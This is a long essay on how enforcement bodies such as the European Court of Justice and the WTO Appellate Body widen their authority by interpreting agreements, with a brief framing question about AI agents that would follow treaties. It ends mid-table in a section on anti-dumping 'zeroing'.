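# How bodies that enforce agreements expand their own authority, and whether an AI enforcer would

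## Why agreements leave gaps and who fills them

Treaties, contracts and constitutions often come with a body that decides whether the parties have kept them, such as a court, an arbitral tribunal or an inspectorate. If that body also attaches consequences to its decisions, it is an enforcer. No agreement settles every case that arises under it, so the enforcer eventually has to decide what the agreement means in a situation its drafters did not cover. If others follow its reading, it has interpretive authority, which can grow well beyond what the parties wrote down. In the 1960s, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that private persons could rely on European law before national courts (the rule of direct effect), though no clause of the treaty said so in general terms. Mandate expansion is growth of this kind without a formal amendment by the parties.

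Some enforcers have expanded their mandates and kept the gains, while governments stopped others. This matters more now that there are more such bodies. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, counted seven permanent international courts in 1985 and 26 at the time of writing. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their users except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would have to read the treaty and act on its own reading, so it could be called an AI enforcer. Whether it would gain authority as courts have is an open question.

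### A closed season on a lake

A hypothetical treaty between two countries that share a lake has one rule: no vessel of either country may take fish from the lake between 1 March and 31 May. Its aim, stated in the preamble, is to let the fish stock recover. A commission of three hears complaints from either government and can suspend the offender's fishing rights for a year. Some years later, a company in one country lays a pipe into the lake from that country's shore, pumps water through a screen all April and keeps the fish. The other government complains to the commission.

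A pipe is not a vessel. If the commission dismisses the complaint, it decides that the closed season restricts only boats, and if it upholds the complaint, it decides that the season covers fishing by any method. The two countries never agreed to either rule. Refusing to rule doesn't avoid the choice, since the pump keeps running and the company will take the refusal as permission.

Dismissal still adds something to the lake treaty, because the idea that whatever a treaty does not forbid it allows is a rule this treaty does not contain. The rule comes from a general presumption in favour of state freedom, which the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927, and the commission has to choose to apply it.

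### Why parties leave gaps

Longer agreements have the same problem. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement runs to 24,000 pages, but *Rules, Disputes and Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger, 2014) describes it as far from a complete contract, meaning one that fixes each party's rights and duties for every possible future. *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi, 2011) reports that most WTO disputes concern vague provisions or matters the agreement does not cover, rather than straightforward breaches of clear duties.

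Agreements leave gaps partly because of the cost of writing them. *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports a result by the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, who separate the cost of writing a contract from the cost of proving a breach afterwards. Suppose a contract grades performance on ten levels. To distinguish every level from every other, the drafter has 45 pairs to tell apart, and an eleventh level adds ten more. The work grows roughly with the square of the number of levels, while each new level helps only in the small share of cases that fall between two old ones. So even tiny drafting costs make a coarse contract the best one, however much is at stake. The cost of proof has no such effect, because the parties pay only to verify what happened.

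Drafters also leave gaps because they cannot foresee everything. The lake negotiators could have written "by any method" with no extra effort, but they did not think of the pipe. Drafters sometimes respond to this limit by leaving whole areas out of an agreement. Maggi points out that the WTO rules cap tariffs but leave most domestic policy to governments, with a few escape clauses for hard times.

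Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose. United Nations Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which is not a treaty but came out of the same kind of bargaining, called for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Because the text did not say "the territories", some governments could read it as meaning all of them and others as meaning only some. More exact wording would probably have failed. Deliberate gaps are harder for an enforcer than accidental ones, because its ruling will defeat a position that one side consciously held when it signed.

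*The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger, 2011) models whether the parties should want a court to fill the gaps, and finds that it depends on how well informed the court is. If the court has accurate information, the parties do best to leave gaps in the contract and tell the court to fill them. If its information is middling, they should write vague terms and let the court interpret them. If its information is poor, they should bar it from completing the contract at all. Much of the benefit comes without anyone bringing a case, because governments that expect a fairly accurate ruling tend to behave well anyway.

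### The interpreter's tools

An enforcer that fills a gap almost never admits to making a rule. It relies on accepted methods of interpretation, which for treaties start with Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The law firm Aceris Law notes that these articles count as customary international law, so they also apply to states outside the Convention. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI agents apply the same default rules.

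Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires treaties to be interpreted in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose (Villiger 2009, *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*). Context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. In the lake dispute, ordinary meaning favours the company but purpose favours the complaint, and the article does not rank them. If both governments had for years let people fish from the shore in April, that practice would help the company.

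Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the negotiating record, either to confirm a reading or to settle one that Article 31 leaves obscure or absurd. Under Article 33, the interpreter of a treaty in several languages presumes that the words mean the same in each and, if a difference persists, looks for the meaning that best reconciles the texts. If the lake treaty's other version used a word closer to "equipment" than to "vessel", the complaint would be stronger.

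Under the principle of effectiveness, an interpreter should prefer a reading that makes the treaty work. The modest form of the principle only forbids readings that leave a clause with no effect. It doesn't rule out the pipe, because a ban on boats has an effect even if pipes are allowed. Under the ambitious form, the interpreter chooses the reading that achieves the treaty's aim, which would rule out the pipe. Judges have refused to go that far. After the Second World War, the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania provided for commissions to settle disputes, and the three governments blocked them by refusing to appoint their members. In 1950 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that the UN Secretary-General could not get around this by appointing a commission's third member when the government had not appointed its own. The court said its duty was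 to interpret the treaties, not to revise them.

A year earlier the same court had been much bolder. After an armed group assassinated the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in September 1948, the General Assembly asked whether the UN could itself claim reparation from a state responsible for injury to one of its agents. *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) held that it could. The judges accepted that the terms of the UN Charter did not settle whether the organisation was a legal person in international law, so they looked at what the Charter did give it, including organs, special tasks and a right to its members' assistance. They reasoned that the UN could not do its work effectively if every claim needed joint action by "fifty-eight or more Foreign Offices", so the members must have given it the capacity to claim.

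Claiming compensation for the victim, rather than for the UN's own losses, required a further step because the Charter did not expressly grant that power. The Court relied on the doctrine of implied powers, under which an organisation has the powers that belong to it "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties". It reasoned that UN protection was essential because agents went on dangerous missions and might lose their independence if they had to look to their own governments for protection. The Court was unanimous on the UN's own losses but split eleven to four on the victim's. Judge Hackworth, in dissent, held that implied powers must flow from an express grant and go no further than exercising that grant requires. The choice between these tests matters because an organisation's functions are broad, and almost anything useful to a function can look essential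 to it.

Someone must also decide whether a dispute falls within the enforcer's authority. If the company's government objects that pipes are outside the commission's authority, the commission normally rules on the objection itself. Article 36(6) of the International Court of Justice's Statute gives that court the same power. Without this rule, any defendant could end a case by denying jurisdiction, but the rule also lets the enforcer decide the limits of its own authority.

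Past rulings are the last tool, and they let the results of the others accumulate. Article 59 of the same Statute makes a judgment binding only on the parties and only in that case, yet in 1949 the judges took the implied-powers test from a 1926 opinion of their predecessor, the Permanent Court, and a rule on reparation from its 1927 judgment. Once the lake commission has ruled on one pipe, lawyers in the next case will argue about the ruling as much as about the treaty. In Maggi's account, precedent reduces later litigation by removing doubt but makes a dispute more likely now.

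### Agent or trustee

Political scientists disagree about how far the parties can rein in an enforcer whose interpretations they dislike. One school treats the parties as principals and the enforcer as their agent. On this view, states create international courts by delegating power they can take back, appoint the judges and can rewrite the mandate, as Alter (2006) explains in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* before criticising the view. They can also cut the budget. A sensible agent anticipates these measures and restrains itself, so the parties seldom need to act.

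Alter objects that principal-agent theory can explain any outcome. Scholars have used it to explain both why the European Court of Justice is under control (its judges serve short, renewable terms) and why it is fairly free (changing the rules takes unanimity). When no sanction follows a ruling, the agent may have obeyed or the principals may have been unable to act, and the record looks the same either way.

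Her alternative builds on Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). People who delegate to save effort choose a faithful delegate and control it closely. Those who want to make a promise believable need a delegate with visibly different values whom they then leave alone, because one who takes orders doesn't make the promise any more believable. Alter calls this second kind of delegate a trustee. The parties choose it for its personal or professional reputation, let it use its own judgment, and have it act for a beneficiary other than themselves.

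Threats work badly on trustees. A government that wants to punish the lake commission must persuade the other government to agree, and that government has just won its case. Judges who believe they are doing their job may also accept a sanction rather than lose their professional standing. Alter still sees ways to influence trustees. Governments choose who gets appointed and can attack a ruling's legitimacy, and courts depend on others to carry out their rulings. The parties can even abolish the office, but then they lose what they wanted it for.

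The evidence is mixed. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the European Commission and found that powers delegated for credibility generally came with tighter constraints, whereas Majone's logic implies looser ones. This is weaker evidence about courts, because the Commission is an executive body. For judges, Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, used WTO appointments to test the agent view, a reasonable choice because Alter also concedes that appointments give leverage. She treats agent and trustee as two ends of a scale, and an enforcer can move along it. An agent that builds a reputation with the people it serves becomes harder to discipline, whatever its founding document provides.

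### Four ways a mandate grows

Mandate expansion is easier to argue about if one can measure it, and four things are open to comparison before and after a ruling.

Subject matter is the range of questions the enforcer decides. If the lake commission starts hearing complaints about fertiliser running off the fields, its range has grown. Access is who may bring a case. The treaty lets governments complain, so a commission that accepted a fisherman's complaint would have added a class of claimant. Legal rank is the standing of a ruling when it conflicts with other law. A ruling that only obliges a government to change its fishing statute ranks lower than one that local judges must apply instead of the statute. The last is effect on non-parties, which can be states that never signed the agreement or signatories that took no part in the case.

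The 1949 opinion is an example of change on this last measure. Israel was not yet a UN member, and the International Court of Justice held that fifty states, as the vast majority of the international community, could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognise. The opinion expanded the UN's mandate but not the Court's own.

### Where gap-filling ends

By these measures, the pipe ruling is ordinary gap-filling whichever way it goes, because it involves the same two governments, the same commission, the same subject of fishing in the closed season, and the same penalty. The fertiliser case is expansion. The purpose of letting the stock recover supports the complaint in both cases, so an appeal to purpose cannot by itself distinguish gap-filling from expansion.

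In Maggi's summary of the trade model, letting a court fill gaps can be worthwhile, but letting it void obligations that the agreement clearly states never is. This rule is good but limited, because the enforcer usually decides what counts as clear. In a separate article, Alter (2008) proposes a narrower test, under which a court exceeds its mandate when it turns a power to bind others into a power to bind the states that created it, which rarely happens. A lake commission set up to fine fishermen would fail this test if it began giving orders to governments, but might pass if it began dealing with fertiliser.

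The *Reparation* opinion has been given both labels. Its judges presented the UN's capacity as already implicit in the Charter. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment on the opinion, cited the Charter's articles on legal capacity and agreements and concluded that the Court "went beyond these articles", notably by allowing claims against any government.

Such disagreements last because the two sides judge decisions by different standards. Those who see the enforcer as an agent compare its decisions with what the parties wanted and are suspicious of any departure. On the trustee view, as Robert Keohane and Ruth Grant put it in a passage that Alter quotes, an official can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the office's jurisdiction and served the purposes for which the authority was granted. The parties' later conduct doesn't settle the matter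 either, because a government that disliked a ruling but left it standing may have come to accept it or may have lacked the votes to reverse it.

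## The European Court of Justice: direct effect and primacy

In 1957 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community and its common market. The treaty had no general rule on whether individuals could rely on its articles in national courts (direct effect), or on what a judge should do when an article conflicted with a national statute (primacy). The European Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interpreted the treaty, supplied both rules. In *Van Gend en Loos* (February 1963) it held that individuals could rely on some treaty articles in national courts, and in *Costa v ENEL* (July 1964) it held that European law takes precedence over conflicting national law.

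### Van Gend en Loos

In September 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a chemical used in glue, from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 per cent. Article 12 of the Treaty of Rome barred member states from introducing new customs duties between themselves or increasing existing ones. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 5. 2. 1963 — Case 26/62* (1963), the company argued that the duty had been 3 per cent when the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1958, and had risen because a new tariff, which the Netherlands had agreed with Belgium and Luxembourg, moved the product to another heading. Customs replied that the product had always belonged under adhesives, which had been taxed at 10 per cent, so the duty had not increased.

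The company appealed to the Tariefcommissie, a Dutch tribunal for customs cases. Article 177 of the treaty let national courts ask the European Court what the treaty meant, a procedure called a preliminary reference. The tribunal asked whether Article 12 gave private persons rights that national courts must protect, and whether the change of heading could breach that article.

The Dutch, Belgian and German governments all argued against direct effect. The Dutch and Belgian governments also denied that the Court had jurisdiction, saying that Dutch constitutional law determined whether the treaty prevailed over Dutch legislation. In addition, Articles 169 and 170 already allowed the European Commission (the Community's executive) or another member state to take a state to the Court for breaking the treaty. The German government maintained that a German law imposing a duty contrary to Article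 12 would be valid in Germany.

Advocate General Karl Roemer, whose job was to give the judges an independent opinion, also concluded that Article 12 bound only states. *Revolutionizing European law* (Rasmussen 2014), a history based on state, private and Commission archives, reports his reasons. Many of the treaty's articles explicitly addressed governments. Member states also differed in how they ranked treaties in their own law, so direct effect would leave companies less certain of their position.

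The judges took jurisdiction by defining the question narrowly. They held that they had to decide only what Article 12 meant within European law and what effect it had on individuals, not how Dutch law ranked treaties. The governments considered the effect on individuals a question of national law, so this definition already decided a good part of the dispute.

To interpret Article 12, the Court looked at "the spirit, the general scheme and the wording" of the treaty, in that order. Under spirit, it found signs that the treaty was more than a contract between governments. A common market directly concerned the people who traded in it, the preamble mentioned peoples as well as governments, and the treaty set up institutions whose powers affected citizens and in which citizens took part through the European Parliament. The Court also relied on Article 177, which let national judges ask it what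 the treaty meant. It reasoned that the states must therefore have accepted that people could invoke the treaty before those judges. The Court concluded that the Community was a new legal order of international law, that the states had limited their sovereign rights for its benefit in certain fields, and that its subjects included the states' nationals.

The Court gave less space to the wording of Article 12. The article was a clear and unconditional prohibition that required states only to refrain from something, and it needed no national legislation to take effect. A judge could therefore apply it as it stood, even though it addressed states. The Court then reasoned that Articles 169 and 170, which let the Commission and governments sue, did not exclude other remedies. Such a suit might come too late to help someone who had already paid the duty, and individuals who watched over their own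 rights would add an effective form of supervision.

Article 177 supports direct effect less strongly than the Court claimed. The treaty made regulations, one kind of Community legislation, directly applicable in every state, so national judges would have had questions to refer to the Court even if no treaty article gave anyone rights. The argument about supervision is more convincing, but it is a reason to want direct effect, not evidence that the six governments had agreed to it.

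The Court held that whether the duty had increased depended on the rate actually applied on 1 January 1958, and that moving a product to a more heavily taxed heading could count as an increase. It left the Dutch tribunal to establish what that rate had been. The Commission, which had argued for direct effect, thought the company was wrong about the increase because officials had in fact been applying 10 per cent.

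### Costa v ENEL

*Van Gend en Loos* left open what happened when a national statute contradicted the treaty. The Dutch constitution, as amended in the 1950s, already put treaty provisions that bind private persons above statutes. In Italy, treaties took effect through an act of parliament, and the 1957 act approving the Treaty of Rome was an ordinary statute. A later statute prevails over an earlier one of equal rank, so any conflicting Italian law passed after 1957 could displace the treaty in an Italian court.

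In December 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry and created a state company, ENEL, to run it. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill and argued before a justice of the peace that the nationalisation breached the treaty. The justice referred questions to both the Italian Constitutional Court and the European Court. The Constitutional Court ruled first, on 7 March 1964, and applied the ordinary rule that a later statute prevails over an earlier one. Italy might have to answer to the other states for a breach, but Italian judges would still apply Italian law.

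The Commission's lawyers worried that an Italian refusal could also undermine the treaty's position in France, because the French constitution gave treaties precedence over statutes only if the other party applied them too.

The Italian government argued in Luxembourg that the reference was inadmissible because the justice had only to apply Italian law. The European Court of Justice answered that Article 177 applied regardless of domestic law. On the main question, it claimed that the treaty, unlike ordinary treaties, had created its own legal system, which had become part of the member states' legal systems. The court reasoned that the states had limited their sovereign rights by setting up a Community of unlimited duration with real powers of its own. They had accepted this system on the basis of reciprocity, so no state could give a later national measure precedence over it.

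The Court then argued from the treaty's structure. If later national statutes could change the force of European law from state to state, people in different countries would have different rights, although the treaty prohibited discrimination by nationality. The treaty expressly stated when a state could act alone and often required prior authorisation, which would be pointless if a state could free itself by passing a law. Article 189 made regulations binding and directly applicable, which would mean nothing if a parliament could cancel them. The Court concluded that no domestic provision, however framed, could override law stemming from the treaty.

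These arguments show that the member states were bound, which the Italian Constitutional Court had not denied. International law already forbids a state to use its own legislation as an excuse for a breach. The dispute was over whether the state's liability also meant that its judges had to set aside conflicting national law, and the Court of Justice justified that step mainly by the need for uniform law. Costa gained little from the ruling. The Court of Justice granted direct effect to only two of the four articles the justice had asked about, and interpreted them in a way that left room for nationalisation.

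### The Legal Service's part

Rasmussen's archival research traces the reasoning in both cases to a source outside the Court, the Commission's Legal Service and its director, Michel Gaudet. Since the 1950s, Gaudet had wanted the judges to interpret the European treaties in the light of a federal aim. Lawyers from the Dutch association for European law brought the Dutch case, and when the reference arrived in August 1962, Gaudet set out three options for the commissioners.

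National courts could apply Article 12 under their own rules on treaties, but they would reach different results, and in Germany and Italy later statutes would override it. Alternatively, the article could bind only states. Citizens could then not challenge a national law that breached it, and the Commission would have to pursue every breach itself. Gaudet preferred a third option, under which any clearly worded treaty rule would apply directly if the European Court interpreted it that way, and would override both earlier and later national law. The commissioners agreed, and the Legal Service presented this position to the Court.

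The Court adopted direct effect and primacy in stages. By Rasmussen's account, the judges split four to three on direct effect. Charles-Léon Hammes, the judge responsible for preparing the case, opposed it, as did Otto Riese and the Court's president, André Donner. Alberto Trabucchi and Robert Lecourt, who had both joined the Court that spring, wrote memoranda in favour and won over Louis Delvaux and Rino Rossi. Trabucchi advised his colleagues to leave primacy to national law "pour le moment" (for the moment), because Germany and Italy would have constitutional difficulties with it. The Court accordingly did not mention primacy in its judgment, and it gave direct effect only to a prohibition. In 1964 it extended primacy only to articles that had direct effect, of which there were few.

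The evidence for the Commission's side is strong because Gaudet's papers survive, but the evidence for the judges' side is weaker. The Court had not opened its archive when Rasmussen wrote, and Trabucchi's memorandum is the only known document from the deliberations. The account of who persuaded whom seems to depend largely on a 2008 interview with Trabucchi's former clerk. Trabucchi also cited a standard work on international law, not the Commission, in support of his view.

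Judges of the Court have usually said that the Court drew the only logical conclusion from the treaty. David Edward, a former judge, found most of the elements of its reasoning in earlier cases, including interpretation by objectives and the 1962 *Bosch* ruling, which gave direct effect to the competition rules. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler argues that the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties would, or at least could, have produced the same result. In his view, the states took the decisive step when they ratified such an unusual treaty, and the Court had the courage to remind them of it.

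Rasmussen replies that *Bosch* was uncontroversial and contained no general theory of European law. He also shows that the drafters deliberately gave private persons less access to the Court than they had under the 1951 coal and steel treaty. The drafters let only the Commission and governments bring cases against states, because they thought this protected individuals well enough. They did not intend preliminary references to be used to enforce the treaty against governments.

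Weiler's claim is plausible for Article 12 alone. Rasmussen accepts that the article would have been self-executing under international law, meaning that judges could apply it without further legislation, and he found no document that settles what the negotiators intended. The claim is much harder to defend for the general rule that the European Court decides which articles national judges must apply and which national laws they must disregard. Under ordinary international law, each state's constitution decides that. The two rulings gave that decision to the Court, so they expanded its mandate even if the outcome for one importer might have been the same.

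### From one ruling to the next

In *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* (1970), a German company had lost part of a deposit because it exported less maize meal than its licence required. A Frankfurt court thought that the deposit system violated the German constitution. The European Court repeated its conclusion from *Costa* that no rule of national law could override law stemming from the treaty, and held that this applied even to constitutional rights. To avoid leaving citizens unprotected, it undertook to protect fundamental rights itself, drawing on the constitutional traditions of the member states. The treaty had no catalogue of rights, so the Court had also widened the range of subjects it could rule on.

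*Van Duyn* (1974) extended direct effect to directives, Community laws that set a result and leave each state to choose the means. Yvonne van Duyn, a Dutch woman, relied on a directive when the British government refused her entry to work for the Church of Scientology. In 1963 the Court had recognised direct effect partly because the rule at issue needed no national legislation, but directives normally do. The Court held that a directive would lose much of its useful effect if people could not rely on it, and it reused the argument that Article 177 presupposes such reliance. Van Duyn still lost, because the Court accepted that Britain could exclude her for her association with the organisation.

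In *Simmenthal* (1978), an Italian company sought a refund of health inspection fees that Italy had charged on its imported beef in breach of European law. The Italian Constitutional Court required judges to refer any statute that conflicted with European law to it and wait for its decision. The European Court held that every national judge must set such a statute aside immediately. It reasoned that direct effect gave people rights from the day a rule entered into force, that primacy made conflicting statutes inapplicable, and that a judge who had to wait could not protect those rights in the meantime. The ruling gave local magistrates a power that Italian law reserved for the Constitutional Court.

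By *Francovich* (1991) the Court no longer needed direct effect to give individuals a remedy against a state. Italy had failed to implement a directive that guaranteed unpaid wages to employees of insolvent companies, and workers could not rely on the directive itself because it did not specify who had to pay. The Court repeated from its 1963 and 1964 rulings that the treaty had created a legal order with individuals among its subjects, and reasoned that their rights would be weaker if they could not obtain compensation. It held that a state must pay if the directive was meant to give individuals rights, its text showed what those rights were, and the state's failure caused the loss. Andrea Francovich did not benefit much, because in 1995 the Court held that the directive did not cover employers like his.

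Governments often won on the facts while the Court established the principle. The nationalisation survived *Costa*, and Britain kept van Duyn out. This made protest less likely, because the governments had little to complain about.

### Why the governments left the rulings alone

Weiler explains the governments' silence as a trade in which they accepted stronger European law because, from the mid-1960s, they also had an informal veto over new legislation. Rasmussen thinks the rulings mattered too little for a trade. There were few preliminary references until the mid-1970s, and national administrations could ignore or contain the results. French courts and officials often did so. The governments cared more about farm policy, the Community's finances and British membership. They could change the treaty only by unanimity, and their bargains on these issues made reopening it too risky. They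 probably never all wanted to curb the Court at the same time.

The Single European Act of 1986 committed the governments to completing the common market, which made the Court harder to ignore. A French government that wanted monetary union could not easily defend courts that disregarded European law. On this account, the doctrine became secure in the 1960s and 1970s largely because it had little practical effect, and by the time it began to matter, governments needed it for a project of their own.

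The member governments never wrote primacy into the treaties. In 2004 they signed a constitutional treaty with an express primacy clause, but French and Dutch voters rejected it. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 has only an attached declaration that recalls the Court's case law. As JURIST's *EU launches infringement procedure against Slovakia constitutional reform* notes, primacy still rests on the Court's recognition of it. The declaration is good evidence that the governments had accepted the doctrine by 2007, but not that they had agreed to it in 1957.

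### Acceptance on conditions

The Court could not make national judges apply its rulings, so it depended on their cooperation. Most of the highest national courts eventually cooperated, but for their own reasons. When the French Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, accepted in 1989 that treaties prevail over later statutes, it relied on the French constitution and not on the special nature of European law. In most cases the result was the same, but a court that grants primacy under its own constitution can also set limits on it.

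The German Federal Constitutional Court did so openly. After the European Court had ruled on the maize deposit, the Frankfurt judges took the same case to the Constitutional Court. In its 1974 decision, *Solange I* (German for "so long as"), the Constitutional Court held that the constitution allowed Germany to transfer powers but not to give up the core of its own constitutional order. So long as the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights comparable to the German one, the Constitutional Court would check European measures against German rights. It found no violation in the maize case.

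By 1986 the European Court had built up its own case law on rights, and in *Solange II* the German judges reversed their presumption. They would no longer review Community legislation against German fundamental rights so long as the European Court generally ensured protection essentially equal to Germany's. The earlier threat of German review had arguably helped bring this about, by giving the European Court a strong reason to develop the rights it had promised in 1970.

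In the *Maastricht* decision of 1993, the German judges held that European law applied in Germany only because the German parliament had approved the treaty that founded the European Union, and only as far as that approval went. They would therefore examine whether European institutions had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their powers. They referred to the methods behind the earlier expansion, namely implied powers and reading a treaty so as to give it the greatest effect. If an interpretation of the Union's powers amounted to an extension of the treaty, it would not bind Germany.

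Both courts could now claim the last word on where European powers end. The European Court based its claim on the treaty and the German court on the German act approving the treaty, and no third court had authority over both. In *Honeywell* (2010), the German judges reduced the risk of conflict by promising to ask the European Court first and to object only if a breach was manifest and significantly shifted the balance of powers.

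### Refusals

Courts in smaller states were the first to refuse to follow the European Court. In 2012 the Czech Constitutional Court declared a European ruling on pensions *ultra vires*, and in 2016 the Danish Supreme Court declined to apply an unwritten European principle against age discrimination. Both disputes were narrow and had few consequences.

The German judgment of 5 May 2020 concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had bought over two trillion euros of mostly government bonds. The European Court had found the programme lawful in 2018. By seven votes to one, the German judges held that the European Court had exceeded its powers (*ultra vires*) in that ruling because its review of proportionality was not comprehensible. They said it had accepted the ECB's stated aim without weighing the effects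 on savers, house prices and public debt. Unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

The ECB supplied documents through the Bundesbank, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the purchases continued. In June 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany. It closed them that December, after the government had formally affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling. The German court obtained an explanation from the ECB but did not change European policy. Its ruling had a larger effect on other governments, which could now cite a respected court that had also rejected a European Court of Justice judgment.

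On 7 October 2021, in case K 3/21, the Polish Constitutional Tribunal went further than the German judges, who had objected to one ruling but accepted primacy in general. It declared provisions of the EU treaties themselves, as the European Court interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The prime minister of the nationalist Law and Justice government had brought the case. The tribunal was objecting to a line of European Court rulings, the latest issued the day before, that let Polish judges examine whether other judges had been properly appointed. In July the tribunal had also rejected the European Court's interim orders about a disciplinary chamber for judges.

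### Commission v Poland and the Slovak amendment

The Commission sued Poland over both decisions, and the Grand Chamber ruled on 18 December 2025 in case C-448/23. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), Poland had breached the primacy, autonomy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law and the binding effect of the Court's decisions. The Court held that Poland could not invoke its constitutional identity to escape the rule of law, a value it had freely accepted when it joined. It also found that the Polish tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three judges in 2015 and of its president in 2016.

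On the question that the German judges had raised in 1993, the Court held that the limits of the Union's powers are a matter of interpreting EU law, which belongs exclusively to the EU courts. A national court that doubts a European ruling may only ask the European Court again through a preliminary reference. The Court had already relied on the autonomy of EU law against rival adjudicators, as in *Achmea* (2018) on investment arbitration, and now it used that principle against constitutional courts. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as covering both identity and *ultra vires* review by national constitutional courts generally, which would include the German court, whose independence is not in question.

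The case is a weaker test of the Court's authority than it looks, because Poland's new government did not defend the tribunal's rulings and formally accepted the Commission's complaints, according to Courthouse News. *Polish Constitutional Tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reports that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation". The tribunal continued to sit, though Polskie Radio reported that its judges had gone unpaid for months after budget cuts. The Polish government supported the Court's ruling because of an election, and another election could end that support.

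On 26 September 2025 Slovakia's parliament put its objection into the constitution, amending Article 7 to give national law precedence in matters of national identity, including family and gender. The Commission opened proceedings on 21 November with a letter of formal notice. It complains that the amendment lets Slovak authorities and courts assess whether, and how far, EU law and the Court's rulings apply in Slovakia (Wahl, 2025, *Slovakia under the EU's Rule-of-Law Eye*). Prime Minister Robert Fico argues that the EU treaties allow states to put national law first in such matters (TASR, *European Commission Launches Infringement over Constitutional Amendment*). The Treaty on European Union requires respect for national identity, but under the Polish judgment a state cannot decide for itself what that covers.

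In February 2026 the Justice Commissioner, Michael McGrath, told the European Parliament that the Commission was still analysing Slovakia's reply, according to Pravda's *Brusel spustil konanie voči Slovensku*. As of early October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a reasoned opinion, the next step in the procedure, and the amendment remains in force. In May, Parliament voted by 347 to 165 to ask the Commission to assess whether there was a clear risk that Slovakia would seriously breach EU values. Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere Comisiei să evalueze dacă există „un risc evident”* lists the challenge to primacy among Parliament's concerns.

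A concrete conflict may arise over same-sex marriage. In November 2025 the European Court held that member states must recognise same-sex marriages concluded in another member state, even if their own law does not allow them. in.gr's *Σύγκρουση Σλοβακίας* (2026) reports that in June Fico called on parliament to pass a law against recognising them. If it does, a Slovak judge hearing such a couple's case will have to choose between Article 7 and the duty in *Simmenthal* to set the law aside.

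## The WTO Appellate Body: zeroing, precedent and the blocked appointments

The European Court's expansion lasted partly because the governments that disliked it could not agree to undo it. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, looked just as safe. For two decades its rulings took effect almost automatically and added a good deal to agreements that the members rarely managed to amend. Then the United States blocked the replacement of Appellate Body members as their terms ended, which it could do without any other member's consent. Since December 2019 the body has been unable to decide an appeal.

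### Why rulings took effect almost automatically

Before 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. A panel of experts wrote a report, but it had legal force only if the member governments adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty that replaced this procedure, introduced reverse consensus, under which a step such as adopting a report goes ahead unless there is a consensus against it. Any member present, including the government that won, can prevent that consensus by formally objecting, and no ruling has ever been stopped this way.

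The rule first applies when a member requests a panel, as a recent case shows. In September 2026 Brazil and the United States held consultations, the compulsory first stage, about extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods. The talks failed, and on 24 November Brazil asked for a panel from the Dispute Settlement Body, the committee of all members that runs the system. The United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A defendant can do this only once. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the committee must set up the panel unless every member, including Brazil, agrees not to.

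A panel normally has three members. Either party may appeal against its report, but only on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven members hear the appeal and must normally report within 60 days, or 90 at most. The committee then adopts their report within 30 days unless there is a consensus to reject it. The losing government has a reasonable time to change its measure, with a guideline of no more than 15 months. If it does not, the winner can ask the committee for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm. The committee grants this request too unless there is a consensus to reject it.

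Governments wanted some protection against bad rulings in exchange for giving up their veto. They got a right of appeal and Article 3.2 of the Understanding, under which rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations provided in the covered agreements". But under the same article, adjudicators are also meant to clarify the agreements by the customary rules of treaty interpretation. Where the text contains no answer, as with the pipe in the lake, an adjudicator cannot follow both instructions.

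Members of the Appellate Body serve four-year terms, renewable once, and the committee still fills each seat by ordinary consensus. A government that lost a case could therefore block the next appointment on its own, even though it could not block the ruling.

### Zeroing

A company dumps goods when it exports them for less than their normal value, which is usually the price at home. The importing country may charge an anti-dumping duty no higher than the margin of dumping, which is the shortfall as a percentage of the export price. Suppose the normal value is 100 and an exporter makes two sales, one at 80 and one at 120.

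| | Normal value | Export price | Difference | Difference after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Second sale | 100 | 120 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20 |

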